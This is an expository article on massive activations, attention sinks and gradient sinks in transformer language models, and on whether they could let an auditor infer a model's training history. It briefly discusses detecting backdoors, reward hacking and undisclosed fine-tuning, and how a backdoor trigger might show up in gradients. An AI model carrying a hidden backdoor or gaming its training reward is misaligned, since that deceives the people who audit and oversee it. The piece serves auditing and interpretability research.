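# Extreme activations in language models as evidence of training history

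## What extreme activations are, and what it would mean for them to record training

An activation is one number in a language model's internal state while it processes a text. Extreme activations are hundreds to many thousands of times larger than the activations around them. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, a typical activation has a size of about 0.2, and the largest exceed 2,000. Most large language models contain a few such values, usually in the same places regardless of the text. Engineers have studied them mainly because they make it hard to run a model in low-precision arithmetic.

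Extreme activations might also be evidence of how a model was trained. They appear during training, so their size and location could show where training had the strongest effect. That would interest an auditor, someone who receives a finished model and wants to know how its developers trained it. The developers, or someone who tampered with the model later, may have added a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model may have learned reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Or someone may have fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a target they did not disclose. Whether extreme activations could reveal any of this depends on what they are and what else can change them.

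### From tokens to gradients

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers (4,096 in LLaMA2-7B) and passes the vector through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update F and adds it:

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

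The running total h is called the residual stream, and each of its d fixed coordinates is called a channel, or dimension. Because layers only add, a large number that one layer writes into a channel stays there until a later layer adds its negative. After each layer, the residual stream for a text forms a grid with one row per token and one column per channel. A ten-token sentence in LLaMA2-7B gives a grid of about 40,000 activations.

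The update comes from two kinds of block. A feed-forward block processes each token separately. An attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a score s for that token and every earlier one, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights, w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j). The weights always sum to one, so an attention head (one of many copies of this calculation that run in parallel) must assign a total weight of one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant.

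RMSNorm divides a token's vector by its root-mean-square size, rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d), before a layer reads it. Models that apply this step before each block, as in the formula above, are called pre-norm models. Suppose a token in a 4,096-channel model has one activation of 2,000 and 4,095 of size 0.2. Its root-mean-square size is about 31, so after division the large value is 64 and the others are about 0.006. Doubling the large value to 4,000 barely changes the next layer's input, because the root-mean-square size also doubles. The large value still comes out as 64, and the others shrink to about 0.003.

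Training also runs the computation backwards to find the gradient, which measures how changing a value would change the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error. The same division applies to the gradient, so doubling the large value roughly halves the gradient that can pass back through RMSNorm to that token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes residual magnitude as having little effect in the forward direction but a consequential one in the backward direction. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Yihong Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to explain why large values form at gradient sinks, tokens that receive much larger gradients than their neighbours. The asymmetry is also the main reason to suspect a link between extreme activations and training pressure, meaning gradient or accumulated weight change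 that concentrates on a particular token, channel, weight or behaviour.

### Four kinds of extreme value

Researchers use several terms for unusually large values, and the terms refer to different things. A massive activation is a single cell of the grid. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for values that exceed 100 in absolute size and are at least about 1,000 times the median size.

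A token with only seven channels might have the values (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 450, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2). The median magnitude is 0.2, and 450 is 2,250 times as large, so it passes both tests for a massive activation. If the values were instead (4, −6, 9, 3,000, 5, −7, 6), the peak would be more than six times higher, but the median magnitude would be 6. The ratio would be only 500, so the vector would contain no massive activation.

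Real models can fail the threshold too. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Luxuan Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a peak of 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at a token whose median activation was 13.9. The peak is about 570 times the median, so the model fails. Twenty of their 24 main models passed. The threshold also works badly for small models, where McClendon and colleagues describe the same pattern at lower values.

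Partly for this reason, Luxuan Chen and colleagues prefer a simpler quantity, the maximum activation M, which is the largest absolute activation anywhere in the model on a fixed set of texts. M involves no ratio test and doesn't specify where in the model the activation occurs. It suits comparisons between models, and it varies by nearly four orders of magnitude across model families.

An outlier dimension is a whole column of the grid, a channel whose values are unusually large or variable across many tokens. Definitions vary. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, require a variance at least five times the average. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, rank all activations in a layer by size and require the channel to reach the top 1% on at least half of the inputs. Mingjie Sun and colleagues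 used a third definition, from earlier work on compression, to identify 10 outlier channels in the smaller of two LLaMA2 models and 25 in the larger. None of these channels carried a massive activation. However, a channel with an unusual weight can carry one. Channel 2100 of LLaMA2-13B does, and other researchers had already identified it by its abnormal normalization weight.

The fourth kind, the attention sink, is a token rather than an activation. It is usually the first token, and it receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks and traced them to softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one. Weight that isn't needed elsewhere must still go to some token, and the first is visible to every later one. They measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model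 predicts text, on a long book. When LLaMA2-13B could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens alongside the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the benefit depended on the tokens' position and hardly at all on their meaning.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token receives, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads meet this threshold. Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, but one can exist without the other. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a model with a bounded function in place of normalization. Its largest activation was 153, compared with 3,818 in the ordinary version,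 but it had more sinks.

### The founding study

Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran several open models on 100 long text sequences and recorded where the extreme values fell. In LLaMA2-7B they always fell in channels 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break, so a text contains at most four of these massive activations. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and fade after layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has them only on the first token, in channels 2100 and 4743, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

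The values barely change with the text. Across the 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. An activation of median size had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

The researchers tested whether the massive activations affect the model's output by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation continue. Setting the four values to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm, and setting the massive activations to their average values left perplexity at 5.47. The model depends on these activations but doesn't use their small variation from text to text.

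Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of input. After RMSNorm, the first token's vector consists almost entirely of its two large channels, so it is nearly the same in every text. Each attention head therefore computes a nearly constant key (the vector later tokens use to score the first token) and a nearly constant value (the vector the first token passes on to them). Later tokens score this key higher than the others, so softmax gives it most of the weight, and every later token receives roughly the same addition.

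If that is right, a model with a built-in constant (a bias) should not develop massive activations to supply one. The team tested this on GPT-2, a small older model, by giving each attention head one extra learned key and value that did not come from any token in the text. The modified model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. Three other ways of adding a bias did not remove them, so the form of the bias matters.

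Later work suggests that neither result holds for every model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the zeroing test on more models. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose from 4.99 to 26 million, but Falcon-2-11B's rose only from 4.91 to 5.28 and Gemma-3-12B's from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no clear indicator of which models would break, and they found that the extra key and value do not work in every architecture. Setting the activations to their averages was still mostly harmless, so the finding that they are nearly constant looks more robust.

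Massive activations hardly depend on the text, so their values must reflect the model itself and, in part, its training. But if softmax attention creates a need for them in almost any model, their presence alone is not evidence of what a particular model learned. An auditor would have to compare them between models to find any such evidence.

### Size, location and triggering inputs

Those differences can be in an activation's size, its location, or the inputs that produce it. Size is the easiest of these to measure, but also to misread. For example, an activation's ratio to the median can rise during training even as the activation shrinks, if the median shrinks faster.

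Location covers both the channel and the token. The channel number appears to be arbitrary. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a training run, and the three shared none of their top three channels. A match between two models can still suggest common descent, though it doesn't show what either was trained on. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, from the same company, both have a massive activation in channel 2070 out of 4,096, which led Mingjie Sun and colleagues to suggest that the second model may have been fine-tuned from the first.

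The position of a sink can carry more information about training. Gu and colleagues trained small models on data in which the second or third position always held the same token, and the sink moved to that token. An auditor who found a sink in the third position might therefore suspect such data. However, Gu and colleagues also moved the sink from the first token to the second by filling the first two positions with random tokens, and spread it over the opening tokens by changing which ones the loss covered. A displaced sink is therefore evidence of something unusual about training, but it has several possible causes.

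Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item of seven models in first position, one at a time, and over 98% produced massive activations. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their vectors had stayed close to their random starting values, probably because training had seldom updated them. In this case, the inputs that fail to trigger an extreme value are fairly specific evidence of what the training data contained little of.

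The trigger can be very simple. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced it in LLaMA-3.2-1B to a single channel, number 894, in the input to one early feed-forward block. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel and below 2 in every other. Random vectors also produced massive activations when their largest value was in channel 894, but not when that value was moved to another channel. Mao and colleagues dispute part of Shangwen Sun's account of how the block amplifies its input, because an approximation it relies on held in only one of their six models. Either way, searching for triggering inputs is feasible, and finding backdoors would require the same kind of search.

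### Depending on training is not enough

An activation depends on training if it differs between models that have the same architecture but were trained differently. For the activation to be useful, an auditor must also be able to infer the training history from it without knowing its other causes.

Probability gives a precise way to state the difference between dependence and evidence. Let A be the measured activation, H the piece of training history the auditor wants to detect, and C everything else that affects A, such as the seed, the optimizer settings and the length of training. Dependence means that A changes when H changes and C stays fixed, which a researcher can check with two training runs. The auditor doesn't know C, so she has to compare the probability of A given H with the probability of A without H, each averaged over the values C could plausibly take. If the two probabilities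 are about equal, A is no evidence for H, even if H strongly affects A in a controlled experiment.

For example, Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and then varied one setting at a time. In one variant they changed β₂, which controls how long past gradients affect the AdamW optimizer's updates. In another they doubled the training data.

| Training run | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
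|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (β₂ = 0.95, 100 billion tokens) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| β₂ = 0.999 | 1,855 | 20.9% | 10.7 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

Each change roughly halved the largest activation, so the activation depends on training. But an auditor who measures about 1,850 cannot tell from that number alone whether the developers trained for longer or used a different optimizer setting. The other columns distinguish these two runs, but they do not single out β₂, because cutting the learning rate to a quarter also lowers both the largest activation (to 1,447) and the share of heads with a sink (to 18.6%). The auditor can interpret these numbers only because someone trained and published the baseline.

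An auditor can remove much of this uncertainty by comparing the model with a reference model, an earlier or related version that shares its architecture, seed and most of its training. The remaining differences come from later training and may be very small. Mingjie Sun and colleagues compared several base models with their chat versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions, and found that the massive activations kept largely the same values and positions. The one exception they reported was Mixtral-8x7B, where the massive activations disappeared from the line-break token. Instruction training changes a model's behaviour in ways any user would notice, so finding the same massive activations in both versions does not show that nothing important happened in between.

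## Gradient build-up at the first token during training

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* provides the most direct support for the idea that extreme activations mark concentrated training pressure. Yihong Chen and colleagues trained language models from scratch, measured the gradient that reached each token during training, and found that the first token typically receives 10 to 100 times as much as the others. They argue that this excess gradient makes the first token's vector grow large.

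Yihong Chen and colleagues asked why training produces such large vectors when a vector's length hardly affects what the next block computes. Most earlier explanations involved some benefit in the forward pass, but theirs concerns the backward pass. They argue that an attention sink collects gradient from the rest of the text, and that a longer vector lets less of that gradient through to earlier layers.

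### How a sink collects gradient

For each token t, an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, one from token t itself and one from every token before it:

y_t = Σ a_tj v_j, summed over all j ≤ t

Here a_tj is the attention weight that token t gives to token j. Suppose training changes the value vector v_s of some token s by a small amount. The output y_t then changes by a_ts times that amount, and this happens at every token t from s onwards. Write g_t for the gradient of the loss with respect to y_t. The chain rule gives the gradient for v_s:

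∇v_s = Σ a_ts g_t, summed over all t ≥ s

The weights that carry information forward from token s also carry gradient back to it. This relationship holds exactly for any token.

A text of four tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose one head gives most of its attention to the first token, with these weights:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
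| From token 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| From token 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| From token 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Column total | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Softmax makes each row of the attention matrix sum to one but does not constrain the column sums. If the four gradients g_t all have length 1 and point the same way, the length of each token's value gradient equals its column sum. The first token's value gradient has length 3.5, which is 21 times the average of 0.17 for the other three.

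Real gradients point in different directions. If the four were at right angles to one another, their squared lengths would add instead, and the first token would receive √(1² + 0.9² + 0.8² + 0.8²), or 1.76. The other tokens would average 0.12, so the ratio would still be about 15.

Yihong Chen and colleagues prove a bound that covers the cases in between. They treat each g_t as a shared average gradient μ plus random noise. Let M be the column total for token s and S the sum of the squared weights in that column. Let σ² limit the size of the noise at each token, and let ρ limit how strongly the noise at different tokens is correlated. Then

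M²‖μ‖² ≤ E‖∇v_s‖² ≤ M²‖μ‖² + σ²S + ρ(M² − S)

where E‖∇v_s‖² is the expected squared length of the value gradient. A larger column total raises both limits. The shared average is an assumption about how gradients behave, and the lower limit depends on it. If μ were zero, the lower limit would be zero too.

Part of the imbalance comes from position alone. Causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the first token is visible to all the others. If each token in the example spread its attention evenly, the first column would total 2.08 and the other three would average 0.64. The first token would then receive about three times as much gradient as each later token, on average, compared with 21 times as much with the sink.

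Gradient also reaches a token through its key and through its query, the vector that the token uses to score others. The key gradient is also a sum over later tokens:

∇k_s = Σ a_ts β_ts q_t / √d_head, summed over all t ≥ s, with β_ts = g_t · (v_s − y_t)

where q_t is the query of token t and d_head is the length of the head's vectors. The extra factor β_ts shrinks when a head already puts nearly all its weight on token s, because the output y_t is then almost equal to v_s. One would therefore expect a strong sink to collect less gradient through its key than through its value.

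A token's query affects only that token's own output. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is one whatever its query is, and its query gradient is exactly zero.

### How a larger vector passes back less gradient

The second step concerns RMSNorm. Let x be a token's residual-stream vector, with d channels. After dividing x by rms(x), RMSNorm multiplies each channel by a learned number called a gain. Write γ for the list of gains and z for the result. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the derivative of z with respect to x is the matrix

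J = (1 / rms(x)) · diag(γ) · (I − xxᵀ / (d · rms(x)²))

The last factor removes any part of a gradient that points along x, since stretching x doesn't change z. It can shorten a gradient but never lengthen it. The gains multiply a gradient's length by at most the largest gain. That leaves the division by rms(x), so

‖∇x‖ ≤ (largest gain / rms(x)) · ‖∇z‖

Continuing the example, suppose a gradient of length 3.5 arrives at RMSNorm's output for the first token and one of 0.17 arrives for a typical neighbour. (This ignores the weights between the value vector and RMSNorm, and the gradient from other paths.) If every gain is 1 and both tokens have an rms of 1, the gradients passed back can be at most 3.5 and 0.17. If the first token's rms is 20 instead, its bound falls to 0.175, which almost removes the imbalance.

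In a model with 4,096 channels, a single activation of 1,280 is enough to give a vector an rms of 20, because 1,280 / √4,096 = 20. Real massive activations are often this large. A value of 20 in every channel would give the same rms. McClendon and colleagues point out that the bound concerns the size of the whole vector, so it does not explain why one or two channels would hold most of that size. They also note that the bound gives a size sufficient to keep the gradient below a chosen level, with no penalty for growing further, so it cannot explain why massive activations often peak and then decline later in training.

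McClendon and colleagues tested the inverse relationship in a model with 51 million parameters. They removed the large channels one at a time and multiplied the first token's gradient by its rms, a product that should stay constant if the gradient is inversely proportional to the rms. The product was 0.94 when they removed the largest channel and between 0.89 and 0.95 for the others. This agrees with the derivation, but the test is weak because removing the largest channel changed the token's rms by only about 5%, which is no more than the spread among the products.

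### Measurements during and after training

Yihong Chen and colleagues trained models of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters on 10 to 26 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. At checkpoints saved during training, they computed the training loss, backpropagated it, and recorded the gradient at each token position. For the value, key and query gradients, they combined the texts in a batch exactly as an optimizer step does, so these measurements are close to the signal used for training at that point.

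A gradient sink is measured by the ratio of the first token's gradient to that of the other tokens at the input to an attention block, just after RMSNorm. The median ratio is typically between 10 and 100. As the equations predict, value gradients spike at the first token, key gradients show a spike several times smaller, and query gradients are fairly flat across positions.

Yihong Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models that other organisations had trained and released, including Qwen3-8B. Nobody outside those organisations has the original gradients, so the researchers ran new backward passes through the finished weights. These passes show that a finished model still sends gradient to its first token, but not how much gradient arrived there during training or which texts it came from. An auditor with only the finished weights would face the same limit.

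The researchers then followed the gradient backwards through each block of their own models. In attention blocks, the first token's gradient grows far more than that of other tokens. RMSNorm then shrinks it, multiplying it by a factor almost exactly inversely proportional to the length of the token's vector. As a result, the gradient in the residual stream is about as large after passing through a block as before, except at some points in the first layer.

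Feed-forward blocks show much less extra amplification at the first token than attention blocks do, so the excess gradient comes mainly from attention. But a few feed-forward blocks add most of the first token's unusual size to the residual stream.

The inverse relationship between vector length and shrinkage follows almost directly from the formula for RMSNorm, so finding it mainly confirms the algebra. The small net change is stronger evidence, because the formula doesn't require the first token to become large enough to offset its extra gradient. Even so, large vectors and large gradients could occur together without one causing the other.

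Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained a separate model with 410 million parameters and tracked it over 56 checkpoints. The largest activation, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320. The attention sink, the excess gradient and the enlarged first-token vector emerged together, in the same middle and late layers, so their timing does not show which causes which either. Finding that out requires changing one and measuring the others.

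### Reducing the gradient and keeping the sink

The change that Yihong Chen and colleagues made is called V-scale. It reduces the gradient that reaches a sink through its value vector and leaves the formula for attention weights alone. It relies on a regularity that earlier researchers had noticed: sink tokens usually have unusually short value vectors. A head that has nothing useful to add can put its attention on such a token and change the output very little. V-scale replaces each value vector v with

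v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a positive number that each head learns during training. It starts near the squared length of a typical value vector.

If a vector's squared length is ten times C, V-scale multiplies it by 0.91 and leaves its gradient nearly unchanged. If the squared length is a tenth of C, V-scale multiplies the vector by 0.09 and shrinks the gradient to between 9% and 26% of its original length, depending on the gradient's direction. V-scale therefore reduces the gradient most for short vectors, where the change to the forward pass should matter least because these vectors already contribute little to the output.

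With V-scale, the median gradient-sink ratio in the 0.3-billion-parameter model fell from about 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's residual-stream vector and the feed-forward outputs that build it up both became clearly smaller. The attention sinks remained, and in several layers they became slightly stronger. The first token still received more gradient than any other, as one would expect, since V-scale still lets gradient flow through the keys.

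V-scale also shrinks values in the forward pass, which might itself explain the smaller activations. Yihong Chen and colleagues therefore included a backward-only control, which keeps the ordinary values in the forward pass and weakens only the gradient that returns through them. Any change in activations under that control has to start with the gradient. The V-scale models also provide some evidence against the forward-pass explanation. Although V-scale acts directly on attention outputs, these shrank only modestly at the first token. The larger reduction was in the feed-forward outputs, which V-scale doesn't modify.

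The smaller activations did little harm. At one billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without. When the researchers rounded the models' weights and activations to 8 bits, using one fixed range for the activations of all tokens, perplexity rose to 33.55 in the ordinary model but only to 25.46 in the V-scale model. A few extreme values stretch a shared range and leave little precision for the rest. The gap was almost the same when the researchers rounded only the final matrix of each feed-forward block and its inputs, which is consistent with the extreme values coming from those blocks.

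Kim and colleagues partly replicate this result. In their ordinary models, the first token's value gradient was 25.4 times the average for the other tokens at 410 million parameters and 28.2 times at 2.8 billion. In versions trained with a learned gate that can turn down each attention head's output, the ratios fell to 5.7 and 4.3. The gate also reduced the smaller model's largest activation, averaged over layers, from 320 to 67.

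The gate shrank the activations, but it also cut the average attention on the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%. The activations may have shrunk because less gradient reached the first token or because the attention sinks had mostly gone. V-scale separates these explanations better because it keeps the sinks, although other designs also remove sinks or massive activations.

Other researchers explain the connection through the forward pass. Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose that the large vector has a nearly constant key, which later tokens can easily single out. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* describes sinks and massive activations as jointly preventing attention from mixing tokens too much. Either account could be true alongside the gradient explanation, since the effects of a large vector are separate from the cause of its growth. But the V-scale models,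 like the one Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained without normalization, show that strong sinks can form without activations of the usual size.

Yihong Chen and colleagues do not claim a full explanation. They studied only dense Llama-like models, in which every token passes through all the weights, and leave open whether the same mechanism operates in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. They also do not rule out effects from the training data, the optimizer or numerical precision. The optimizer almost certainly matters, since McClendon and colleagues found raw gradients too weak to sustain the large channels on their own.

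### Attention routing and subject matter

If the gradient explanation is right, a massive activation at the first token is evidence of training pressure. But that pressure has little to do with what the model was learning, which limits the activation's use to an auditor.

Under causal masking, the first token cannot attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same whether a recipe or a legal contract follows. Its gradient depends on the later text only through a sum over all the later tokens, and training combines these sums across many texts. The RMSNorm bound depends on the length of the resulting gradient, not its direction. Chemistry papers and poems would therefore put the same pressure on the first token if their gradients were equally large and equally aligned, and if later tokens attended to it equally.

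The first token's meaning also matters little. Yihong Chen and colleagues joined their training documents with separators and added no special token to mark the start of a text, so the first token in a training window could be almost any word or fragment. The gradient sink still formed there.

Kim and colleagues tested position and token identity separately. They replaced one token in ordinary passages with an end-of-text token, at different points, and recorded which position became the strongest sink. For the model without a gate, the last column of the table compares the value gradient at the inserted token with the average at other positions.

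| Position of the end-of-text token | How often it was the strongest sink | Gradient relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the passage | 93% | 41.0 |
| One quarter through | 88% | 28.6 |
| Halfway through | 91% | 25.3 |
| Three quarters through | 95% | 20.9 |

The rest of the passage stayed the same, but the sink mostly moved with the inserted end-of-text token, which also received a large gradient. When that token was not at the start, the first position was no longer the main sink but still received 24 to 29 times the average gradient. So a large gradient at a token does not show that the token is the main sink or that its content was important in training. Of the sinks that formed naturally outside the first position, 43% to 45% were on punctuation, line breaks and similar separators.

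An auditor learns little more by measuring the gradient as well as the activation. A gradient ratio of 40, for example, also occurs in ordinary models. She cannot tell from either measurement which texts the developers used, what they rewarded or whether anyone added a backdoor.

The first derivation applies to every token, not only the first, so it leaves open the possibility that a backdoor trigger also collects gradient. This should happen in texts that contain the trigger if training the backdoor made many later tokens attend to it. The auditor could measure the effect only if her test texts included the trigger.

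The relationships between gradient and vector length fit the common pattern somewhat less well in Qwen3-8B than in the other released models, which might reflect training history more directly. Yihong Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's post-training, the further training after pretraining, may be responsible. This is only a guess because it is based on one model. Repeating the measurement on the same model before and after post-training would test it.

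## How seed, optimizer and weight decay set location and size

The RMSNorm bound does not determine which channels hold the first token's length or when they stop growing. McClendon and colleagues investigated both questions by following models through training and changing the settings partway. They found that the large channels differ from one random seed to another and that weight decay limits how large activations get. The seed and weight decay are settings of the training run, unrelated to the subject of the training texts.

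### How AdamW changes a gradient

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW instead keeps two running averages for every weight: a, the average gradient, and b, the average squared gradient. It then updates the weight by

w_new = w − η(a / √b + λw)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient.

AdamW moves each weight in proportion to a / √b, where a is a running average of the weight's gradient and b is a running average of the squared gradient. Dividing by √b removes the gradient's scale. If one weight's gradient is always 1 and another's is always 0.001, a / √b equals 1 for both, and they move equally fast. A weight whose gradient averages 0.001 but typically swings by 0.1 in either direction moves much more slowly, because a / √b is only about 0.01. AdamW therefore moves a weight furthest when its gradient keeps the same sign,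 whether or not the gradient is large.

The term λw is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. McClendon and colleagues trained their main model, which has 51 million parameters, with a λ of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0006. At that peak rate, decay removes 0.006% of a weight at each step, so a weight with no gradient to maintain it would lose half its value in about 11,600 steps. The run lasted 40,000 steps.

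The last matrix in every attention and feed-forward block has one row per channel, which determines what the block adds to that channel. McClendon and colleagues call a channel's rows across all blocks its writer rows. Whether a channel grows depends largely on whether the optimizer enlarges its writer rows faster than weight decay shrinks them.

### Why single channels become large

RMSNorm would shrink a token's gradient just as much if the length of the token's vector were spread over all its channels. Rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it, could give a model with the same outputs and no unusual channels. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why trained models have unusual channels anyway.

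The experiment used a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. A typical layer had 20 to 60 channels whose activations ever exceeded 6. The main measure was kurtosis, which rises when a few values are much larger than the rest. A vector with no preferred channels should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's vectors had a far higher kurtosis, and rotating them at random lowered it to almost exactly 3.

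Elhage and colleagues first suspected that the large values came from LayerNorm, a predecessor of RMSNorm that treats channels individually. They replaced it with a version that treats all channels alike, but the large values remained. They then tested whether rounding error was the cause by training a model with a fixed random rotation at every point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The unusual channels disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks used for their calculations. The model performed as well as before, so it did not need large values in particular channels of the residual stream.

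That left the optimizer as the most likely cause. Adam, from which AdamW derives, rescales the gradient of each stored weight separately, so its result depends on the coordinates used for the weights. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a follow-up, explains this with a thought experiment in which someone rotates a network's parameters, trains the network and rotates the parameters back. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

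An example with two weights shows how Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1). Adam's first step divides each number by its own size, so the step is proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.8, −1.4), and Adam's step is proportional to (1, −1). In the original axes, that step is proportional to (1.4, 0), which changes only the first weight.

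Elhage and colleagues did not consider the case against Adam conclusive. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained with Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update to a weight matrix as a whole. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04 in their model and 1,818.56 in standard models, which shows that a model can work without outliers. However, they also changed RMSNorm to use a single gain for all channels and added a learned projection to the embeddings, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to Muon.

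### Which channels, and when

If AdamW favours individual channels but no channel is special in advance, chance should determine which ones become large. McClendon and colleagues compared training runs that shared an architecture and data but had different seeds.

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels at the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51 million parameters | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
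| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The lack of overlap among the three Pythia runs would be expected if each run's three channels were drawn at random from 1,024. The two smaller runs share channel 399, but one match is too little to suggest that the architecture makes that channel more likely to stand out. The seed also affected how many channels stood out, which layer they first appeared in and which token became the sink.

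These channels become fixed early. In the default Pythia-410m run, the final top three channels held the first three ranks from about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, until the end at step 143,000. The order among other channels was less stable, and the channel in fourth place later collapsed. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. The top three were also the same for ten unrelated passages of text.

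The same three channels stayed largest throughout the last 97% of pretraining, which limits what an auditor can infer from location in a run like this one. Fine-tuning may not change which channels are largest either.

Some of the bias towards particular channels exists before training starts. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained models and recorded which channel of the final layer had the highest value. A few channels had the highest value far more often than chance would predict. The tokens these models predicted as most likely depended on the seed. Li and colleagues did not test whether the favoured channels later carry the massive activations. In the 51-million-parameter model, the channel with the largest activation changed during training, which suggests that an early lead does not determine where the massive activations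 end up.

Li and colleagues also traced the attention sink to initialization. At position i, an untrained attention head averages roughly equally over i tokens, and averaging i unrelated vectors divides their variance by i. The average at the first position includes only one vector, so only the first token keeps its full variance. When the researchers scaled attention outputs to even out this difference and trained a small model, almost no heads developed a sink. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 21.02, compared with 21.33 for the ordinary model. If this explanation is right, the architecture favours the first token whatever the seed, while the channel is left to chance.

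### How size changes during training

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, had earlier tracked the size of massive activations in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At dozens of checkpoints, they measured the ratio of each layer's largest activation to its median. No model had massive activations at the start. By the end, the ratio reached 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest. In middle layers it usually kept rising, more and more slowly, while in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then fell. One formula describes both patterns:

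r(t) = A e^(−κx) log x + K, where x = τt + t₀

Here t is the training step, A sets the height of the curve, and κ sets how quickly it falls after a peak. The constants τ and t₀ set its timing, and K is the level it eventually approaches. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted the five constants separately for each of 188 layers, and the formula accounted for 98.4% of the variation on average. With that many adjustable constants, such a close fit mainly shows that the curves are smooth, and it doesn't explain what causes them.

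The researchers then tried to predict the constants from the architecture alone. On held-out layers, they explained 85% of the variation in K but only about 6% of the variation in τ. They suggest that timing may depend on the optimizer or the order of the training data.

In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising to about 400. McClendon and colleagues therefore measured the activations directly and looked for what caused the peak.

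### The balance between growth and decay

Let w be a vector of all the writer rows for one channel, and g the gradient on those rows. McClendon and colleagues define the maintaining force as

G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²

where ⟨w, g⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors. G measures how fast training lengthens w, as a fraction of its current length. Decay shortens w at the fractional rate λ, so w grows when G is greater than λ and stops growing when the two are equal. For a model trained with AdamW, the comparison has to use the rescaled gradient, since that is what changes the weights.

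Predicting the size of the peak takes two more assumptions. The first is that the activation's size s is proportional to the length of w. The second is that the rescaled force falls with the square of the activation, so that G = c / s² for some constant c. At the peak c / s² = λ, which gives

s_peak = √(c / λ)

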